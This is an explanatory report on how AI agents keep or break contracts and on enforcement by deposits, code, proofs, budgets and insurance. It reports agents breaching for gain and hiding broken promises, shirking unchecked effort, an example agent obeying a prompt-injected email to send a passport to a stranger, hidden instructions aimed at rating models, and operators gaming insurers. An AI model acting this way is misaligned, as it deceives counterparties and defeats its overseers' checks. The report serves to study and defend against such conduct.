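The agents were partly following instructions, since the customer's prompt asked it to perform the contract so as to maximise its own utility, "choosing how much you wish to pay". Adding an instruction not to break the contract first, or a warning that an agent could lose future contracts if it did, cut breach rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both additions, customers' results fell toward those of the conditional complier, and caterers' results fell well below them. The warning was only a sentence in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how agents behave when they actually have future business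 to lose.

Agents also break less formal promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine models that they had publicly announced a move in a one-round game, and then let them choose privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. They took 72.9% of the chances to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the chances to gain at its expense. Most models usually didn't acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. The researchers had chosen the announcements, so the models may not have treated them as their own promises.

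### When future business deters breach

Breach is more expensive if it ends a valuable relationship. Suppose an agent can gain *g* once by breaking a contract, after which the other side never deals with it again. The relationship was worth *v* to it in every later period, and δ is its discount factor, as in Rubinstein's game. The agent loses

*v*δ + *v*δ² + *v*δ³ + … = *v*δ/(1 − δ).

It does at least as well by keeping the contract if this loss is no smaller than *g*, which means

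δ ≥ *g*/(*g* + *v*).

If a breach brings a one-time gain of 10 and the relationship is worth 2 per period, δ must be at least 10/12, or 5/6. Sajja and colleagues prove the same condition for ContractSim, with the minimum δ written as (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the payoff from a breach, *R* the payoff when both sides comply and *P* the payoff after trust has collapsed.

The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the parties will deal again, as it can with agents that rig repeated contests. If it measures only that chance, a value of 5/6 means that the parties expect five more deals, worth 2 each, which exactly offsets the gain of 10.

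The condition assumes that no contract is known to be the last. If both sides know that the tenth contract is the last, nothing deters a breach of it. Since they expect that breach anyway, honouring the ninth earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier contract, back to the first.

It also assumes that the other side always notices a breach. If it notices only half the time, the expected loss halves and δ has to be at least 10/11. A customer that can't see the caterer's kitchen may also mistake accidentally spoiled ingredients for a breach and end a good relationship.

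Disposable identities weaken this deterrent just as they weaken ratings, because an agent that can win the same business under a new name loses only the registration fee. If δ is 0.9, other firms would have to refuse to deal with newcomers for eight periods to deter a breach with the numbers above, and honest newcomers would have to wait just as long.

Even a waiting period may not be enough, because an attacker can register spare names early and let them age. Unless others can verify which company is behind an agent, the waiting period has to be costly, for example by requiring the agent to do a series of badly paid jobs.

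### Three views of profitable breach

Some breaches are plainly failures by the agent that benefit nobody, as when a caterer runs out of tomatoes or misreads a clause. A deliberate breach can also be a strategic mistake, because others won't contract with an agent they expect to cheat. Sajja and colleagues prove that an agent whose behavior the other side can foresee does best by committing to comply as long as the other side does.

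That argument covers only breaches serious enough to make the victim regret signing. In one of the test contracts, the last payment was $6 out of $180. A caterer that expected to lose the $6 might well sign anyway.

A second view is that the agent is serving its principal loyally. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's bank account should pursue that person's goals unless told otherwise. It shouldn't give the money to charity, or accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely. By that standard, a customer's agent that kept the last $6 did its job.

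But the principal's instructions are an incomplete contract too. An employee told to maximise profit understands without further explanation that suppliers must still be paid. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to fill such gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms and institutions that surround a contract. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) looks for guidance in the common law of agency, the legal rules for people who act on another's behalf.

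An agent that breaches a contract to save its principal $6 also serves the principal badly if it exposes them to a lawsuit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that the law doesn't generally treat an AI agent as a person who must answer for a breach, but that the people or companies behind it may still be liable.

Lawyers have a third view, called efficient breach. Suppose the translation firm has agreed to translate the Polish manual for €350. The translation costs the firm €200 and is worth €500 to the manufacturer. Another client then offers €700 for the same slot, for work that would also cost the firm €200. If the firm breaks the first contract and pays the manufacturer €150 in compensation, the manufacturer is as well off as if it had received the translation. The firm earns €700 − €200 − €150 = €350 instead of €150. On this view the law should permit the breach, because it makes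 the firm better off without making anyone worse off.

The breaches in ContractSim don't meet this standard, because the agents paid no compensation. Withholding the last payment creates no value and only moves money from the caterer to the customer. Some of the caterers' breaches might have met half of the standard. In the harshest environment, the ingredients for a soup could cost more than the $3 it was worth to the customer, so not making it could save the caterer more than the customer lost, but the customer still bore that loss.

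Efficient breach is controversial even between people. Compensation often leaves out losses that are hard to prove, and many European legal systems let the victim insist on performance. AI agents may also need efficient breach less, because they can renegotiate in seconds. The translation firm's agent could offer the manufacturer €250 to release the firm from the contract, which would leave both better off than if the firm kept the contract. The manufacturer could hold out for as much as the €350 the firm would gain from being released, but it would at least have agreed to the price.

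A principal can settle much of this in advance by telling its agent to keep its contracts and specifying when it may pay to get out of one. In ContractSim, a single sentence of instruction made a large difference. But the other party can't see that sentence, and a principal that profits from breach has a reason to leave it out.

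## Enforcement by code, proof, deposit and insurance

Sajja and colleagues conclude from their ContractSim experiments that instructions in a prompt aren't enough to make agents keep their contracts, and that agents will need institutional incentives. The simplest such incentive is a deposit that the agent loses if it breaks the contract.

### Deposits

Suppose a breach earns an agent €10 and the other side detects it one time in four. A deposit of *D* then costs a cheat *D*/4 on average, so it has to be at least €40. If *g* is the gain from a breach and *p* the probability of detection, the condition is

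*D* ≥ *g*/*p*.

This assumes the agent keeps the €10 even when caught. If it has to give the money back, a breach earns it only €7.50 on average, and a deposit of €30 is enough.

Better detection can reduce the deposit needed. Xiong and colleagues explain that ERC-8004, the standard for agent registries, scales its checks with the value at risk. Customer ratings may be enough for a low-value task, while for a high-value one somebody with money at stake can run the work again. If rerunning the work catches nine breaches in ten, the deposit needed falls from €40 to just over €11.

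At an interest rate of 8% a year, locking up €40 for a week costs about six cents. If the deposit must stay locked for three months so that the customer has time to complain, it costs 80 cents, which is a lot for a job with a profit of €2. An agent with 1,000 such jobs open needs €40,000 in deposits. The same €40 can't safely back several jobs, because an agent that broke ten contracts together would gain €100 and lose at most €40.

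Honest agents also lose deposits when the judge makes mistakes. Say the judge finds a breach in 25% of the cases where there was one and in 5% of the cases where there wasn't. Only the difference between these rates deters cheating, so with *q* for the rate of false findings, the deposit has to be at least

*g*/(*p* − *q*) = €10/(0.25 − 0.05) = €50.

An honest agent now loses €2.50 per job on average and has to add that to its price. If *q* rises to 20%, the deposit has to be €200 and an honest agent loses an average of €40 per job. That is four times what a cheat stood to gain, so no honest firm would stay in the market.

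If the forfeited money goes to the customer, the customer has a reason to invent breaches, or to demand €30 for not complaining. Destroying the money removes most of that temptation but leaves real victims without compensation. Either way, both parties have to trust whoever decides whether a breach occurred, and an attacker can still bribe the judges or use a side contract of the kind that defeats some escrow designs.

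### Contracts that agents write as code

The parties don't need a judge when a program can check the work. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes an agent that hires another to run a computation. The buyer's agent pays into a smart contract, the seller's agent submits a cryptographic proof that it completed the computation, and the contract verifies the proof and releases the money. The two agents have to trust the contract's code and the blockchain, but not each other. This suits computations that come with a checkable proof, but nobody knows how to write a proof that a Polish sentence is good.

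Code can also tie several deals together. Suppose the translation firm must license a glossary from a third company before it can start on the manufacturer's safety manuals. If the firm buys the licence first, the manufacturer can then lower its offer, a problem known as hold-up. Duffie and Wang, in *Smart Contracting in Network Markets*, analyse a protocol in which each firm gives the terms offered to it a "green light", and all the contracts become binding together or not at all. They find that this eliminates hold-up in the networks they study. The protocol wouldn't help if the firm built the glossary itself under a contract the parties could later renegotiate.

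In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes a project with Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa in which agents negotiated agreements and enforced them as smart contracts. He says blockchains let agents set up enforcement systems that "cannot be undermined".

The three researchers and several others published related measurements in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), with part of the funding from ARIA. They enforced the contracts with Python programs in an isolated test environment instead of a blockchain, so the results concern what agents write into their contracts, not how well a blockchain protects them.

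One of their games was a prisoner's dilemma with an extra choice. Besides cooperating or defecting, each player chose a high or low level of effort, which no contract could observe. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, played against copies of themselves. On average, they reached the best joint outcome in this share of games:

| What the prompt told the agents to maximise | No contract | Contract in ordinary language, not enforced | Contract in code, enforced |
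|---|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff | 0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| The group's total | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

With enforced code, the selfish agents cooperated in 82% of games but reached the best outcome in fewer than half of those. They did what the contract's code could check and saved effort on the rest. Without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and cooperative agents shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

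The most surprising result is in the middle row: when the prompt didn't tell agents to be selfish, an unenforced agreement in plain English worked about as well as code. The bottom row mainly shows that the models followed an instruction. Huang and colleagues conclude from it that agents need to care about one another's welfare, but concede that a single selfish agent can exploit a group of cooperative ones.

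They also prove that in some environments no contract can make selfish agents reach the best outcome, but the theorem assumes most of its conclusion, because its premise is that in some situations no available contract makes the best outcome an equilibrium. The paper's two examples of when this happens are more useful. In one, cheating leaves the same evidence as honest work. In the other, the gain from cheating exceeds the largest possible penalty, as when an agent can gain €200 from a breach and lose only its €40 deposit.

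Agents also wrote poor contracts when good ones were possible. In another game, selfish agents shared a pond of fish that regrew at a known rate, so they could have written a perfect catch limit. Their code contracts set limits far too low. With these contracts, the agents caught about 65% of what the pond could sustain, compared with 84% without a binding contract, although the fish lasted 8.3 months instead of 6.2. The agents renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which their contract was provably inefficient.

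### Formal and natural-language contracts compared

That study enforced only the code contracts, so it can't separate the effect of code from the effect of enforcement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) enforces both kinds of contract, which makes for a cleaner comparison.

Two AI models cross a board of 16 squares and pay a chip of the right colour for each square they enter. One starts with red chips and the other with blue. On some boards, neither can reach the goal without two of the other's chips. The players can promise to pay for each other's moves. Without a contract, they broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

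Before the game, the players could negotiate a contract in one of two forms:

- In the formal version, a judge model turned their agreement into a list of squares with the player who would pay for each. Both players had to accept the list, and a program then transferred the chips automatically.
- In the natural-language version, the judge reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. If it did, the chips moved automatically too.

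On the boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with formal contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language contracts.

Natural-language and formal contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game. The players needed four chips from each other in total, so they usually had to make further deals. Players with natural-language contracts proposed only 1.4 of these per game, compared with 3.0 under formal contracts. When they refused a deal, they cited their contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under formal contracts. A vague agreement seems to have made them think they had settled everything. If so, a short list of what remained open might have helped as much as the formal language did.

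On boards where only one player needed help, formal contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A stronger agent that understood this might refuse to sign.

These differences are small and come from a simple game. The six models were all released in 2025 or earlier, and each played against a copy of itself, mostly once per board. The judge was accurate, but no player tried to fool it. A dishonest player could word a promise so that its partner reads it one way and the judge another. The formal version offers some protection, because the partner sees the judge's reading before accepting.

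### Flaws in the code

Code that enforces a contract can itself be insecure. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026) found that contracts written by language models often have serious security flaws and need extensive auditing before use. Once a contract is on a blockchain, its owner may be unable to fix it.

Attackers can use AI to look for these flaws. *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, a December 2025 post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes research in which two AI agents found two previously unknown flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694. For one of the agents, GPT-5, the search cost $3,476, so the profit was small. But checking one contract cost only $1.22 on average, and models have improved a lot since. At that price, even an escrow holding €350 is worth checking for flaws, though the buyer can check the contract first for the same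 price.

A secure program may still not do what the parties agreed. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how faithfully the Python code matched the agreements, though they thought it usually did. One remedy is a Ricardian contract, an idea from 1996 that links a legal text to code that carries it out, so a court can fall back on the text if the code goes wrong. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract* reports the companies' claim that two incorporated agents negotiated, signed and executed one. The claim covers a single deal, and resolving a disagreement between the text and the code will be harder.

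### Proof-carrying contracts

A smart contract controls what happens on a blockchain, but an agent that books hotels or sends documents acts outside it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi published in October 2026, proposes a way to enforce agreements for such actions too. The agent has to prove that each action respects the contract before it can take that action.

In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa.

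1. The two sides sign a contract in a formal language. It limits travel spending to €2,000 including fees, allows the family's passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. No formula can rate a hotel, so the parties name an "expert", a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth.
2. A third party runs the Airlock, a sealed environment that holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The parties don't have to take the third party's word for what it is running, because the hardware can certify which software is loaded. The agency's agent works inside the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools.
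3. For each tool call, the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the contract's conditions will hold throughout, whatever the tool answers and whatever the agent can't see. The Airlock itself works out the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one.
4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the call. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.
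5. When the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

Suppose the agent has committed €900 for the first night. It cannot prove that a second booking of at most *m* euros is allowed unless 900 + *m* ≤ 2,000, so any booking above €1,100 fails. AP2 relies on the agent to stop one open mandate from covering several purchases, whereas here the Airlock keeps the running total.

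The example agent is dishonest. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating. It asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. Later it reads an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger, and tries to do so. The Airlock doesn't detect the prompt injection, but it blocks the call because there is no valid proof that the stranger is the consulate.

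Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment for every possible agent, including a malicious one, and that the contract ends as agreed. They checked the mathematics by computer. The guarantee assumes that the proof checker and the Airlock's software work and that the tools' descriptions are accurate. The proofs needn't slow the check much, since the agent does the hard work of finding them and the Airlock only verifies them.

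A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, so an attacker's best option is to corrupt the premises. A hotel with fake photos and reviews could get an 8 from the expert. Under the contract, that 8 counts as true, so the agent can correctly prove that the booking is allowed. If the consulate's website wrongly shows the visa as granted, the agency can prove completion and collect the €300 for a trip the family can't take.

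A badly written contract fails even when every report is true. The family's contract doesn't require good value, so the agent can spend €1,999 on rooms available elsewhere for €1,200, and choose the ones that pay a commission. For the Polish manual, "every page delivered and rated at least 8" is easy to formalise, but the firm would then translate to get a high score from the rating model, and could even hide instructions to that model in the file. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reviewed templates for common transactions, which should catch the obvious omissions.

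### Limits on what an agent may use up

Some losses involve no dishonesty. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that ran four research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived.

Ye and Tan's remedy, published in January 2026, is a contract with seven parts,

*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ).

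*I* and *O* specify the inputs and outputs, *S* the tools and skills the agent may use, *R* its budget for each resource, and *T* when it starts and how long it may run. Φ lists the criteria for success, and Ψ lists the events that end the contract whether or not those criteria are met. A monitoring program tracks consumption and stops the agent when any budget runs out. The contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled.

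An agent that delegates work can't hand out more than its own budget. With 100,000 tokens, it could give 40,000 each to two sub-agents but not to three. In Ye and Tan's experiments no agent broke this rule, and the contracts cut token use by 90% in tasks that agents revise repeatedly. The monitor has to run outside the agent, because models often exceed a tight budget when a prompt merely asks them to stay within it.

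The monitor limits what the agent spends but doesn't control what the principal gets in return. The contract counts as fulfilled when the weights *w*ᵢ of the criteria that the agent has met add up to at least a threshold θ. Suppose the manufacturer gives correct spelling and consistent terms a weight of 0.3 each, gives correct safety warnings 0.4, and sets θ at 0.6. The firm can then get the safety warnings wrong and still fulfil the contract, even though they matter most. The manufacturer can prevent this by making correct safety warnings a separate requirement.

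A strict budget also creates a new vulnerability, because a hostile counterparty could keep asking questions until the agent runs out of tokens and the contract ends. If the token counts come from the company that sells the model, the principal has to trust that company not to inflate them.

### Insurance and how to game it

Someone still has to pay when a safeguard fails, and a deposit covers losses only up to its own amount. Insurance can cover larger losses by pooling them. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studies how an operator, the company that runs an insured agent, could cheat its insurer.

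In Chen's scheme, the operator pays a premium and also a toll for each risky action, such as a refund that a customer-service agent issues. The toll depends on exposure, the total amount the agent's actions have put at risk. If Φ now stands for the charge on a given exposure, an action that raises exposure from *E* to *E* + *e* costs

Φ(*E* + *e*) − Φ(*E*).

The insurer compares each action with a safe default, such as asking a human. If the agent has used up its reserve budget, the system blocks the action or sends it to a person.

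Chen lists five ways to game this:

- **Splitting an action into small pieces.** This gains nothing, because the tolls for the pieces add up to the toll for the whole.
- **Choosing the safe default after seeing the toll.** An operator could pick a default almost as risky as the action and make the action look harmless. The contract therefore fixes the default in advance.
- **Spreading actions over several agents.** If Φ(*E*) = *E*²/1,000, an exposure of €100 costs €10, but two agents with €50 each would pay only €2.50 apiece. The insurer should add up the exposure of all agents under common control before it calculates the toll, which brings the charge back to €10.
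- **Using a model that produces broken commands.** If a command is unreadable, the action never happens and the operator pays no toll.
- **Declaring a reliable model and running another.** Chen proposes a menu of terms for different models, with penalties that make honesty at least as profitable as lying.

For broken commands, let *V* be what a successful action is worth to the operator, μ its average toll and *C* the cost of a failure. A higher failure rate pays only if

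μ > *V* + *C*.

If an action is worth €3 (*V*), its toll is €5 (μ) and a failure costs €1 (*C*), each broken command saves the operator €1 compared with one that works. Chen proposes sending broken commands to a human and charging the operator a fee. A fee of at least μ always removes the advantage, and the insurer can set it without knowing *V* or *C*.

The condition also shows that the threat is smaller than it looks. If *C* isn't negative, a failure can be profitable only when the action is worth less than its toll, in which case the operator would do at least as well by not attempting it. A more likely danger is that an insurer mistakes an incompetent model for a careful one. In Chen's data, about 36% of the commands from one model, Kimi K2.5, were invalid, and a naive insurer would have recorded each one as an avoided risky action.

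Chen proves that, with all these clauses in place, an operator can't gain from any of the five tricks. At a suitable premium, the insurance is also worth buying for an honest operator, and the insurer doesn't lose money on average. The proof relies mainly on the assumption that the insurer can recognise every agent an operator controls, however the operator disguises them. False names succeed in auctions because the auctioneer can't do this. An insurer that can audit its customers' accounts would find it easier, but could still miss some agents.

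Model substitution raises a similar problem, because penalizing it presumably requires evidence of which model ran. The five tricks also leave out insurance fraud through invented losses. An operator could have its agent make a harmful "mistake" that pays an accomplice, then share the compensation. Chen separately warns that a contract nobody can game may still cover an agent that is unsafe because outsiders can hijack it.

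### ARIA's arena

ARIA plans to let people attack safeguards like these in a working economy. It says the Scaling Trust Arena will be a physical space in the UK where AI agents run organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. The prize pool is several million pounds, part of a programme worth nearly £50 million.

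ARIA originally planned to open the arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to do so in early 2027. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are building it with ARIA, which has published an initial specification and asked for comments. ARIA is also still accepting proposals for open-source negotiation and security tools that anyone in the arena could use.

Such a place could test combinations that separate papers leave out. For example, a red team might fool the expert model that releases an escrow, or register ten agents that an insurer mistakes for ten unrelated firms. The results will depend partly on the prizes. If a flaw also exists in protocols that real businesses use, a team that finds it might earn more by keeping quiet, so the organisers will have to pay enough to make reporting it more profitable.
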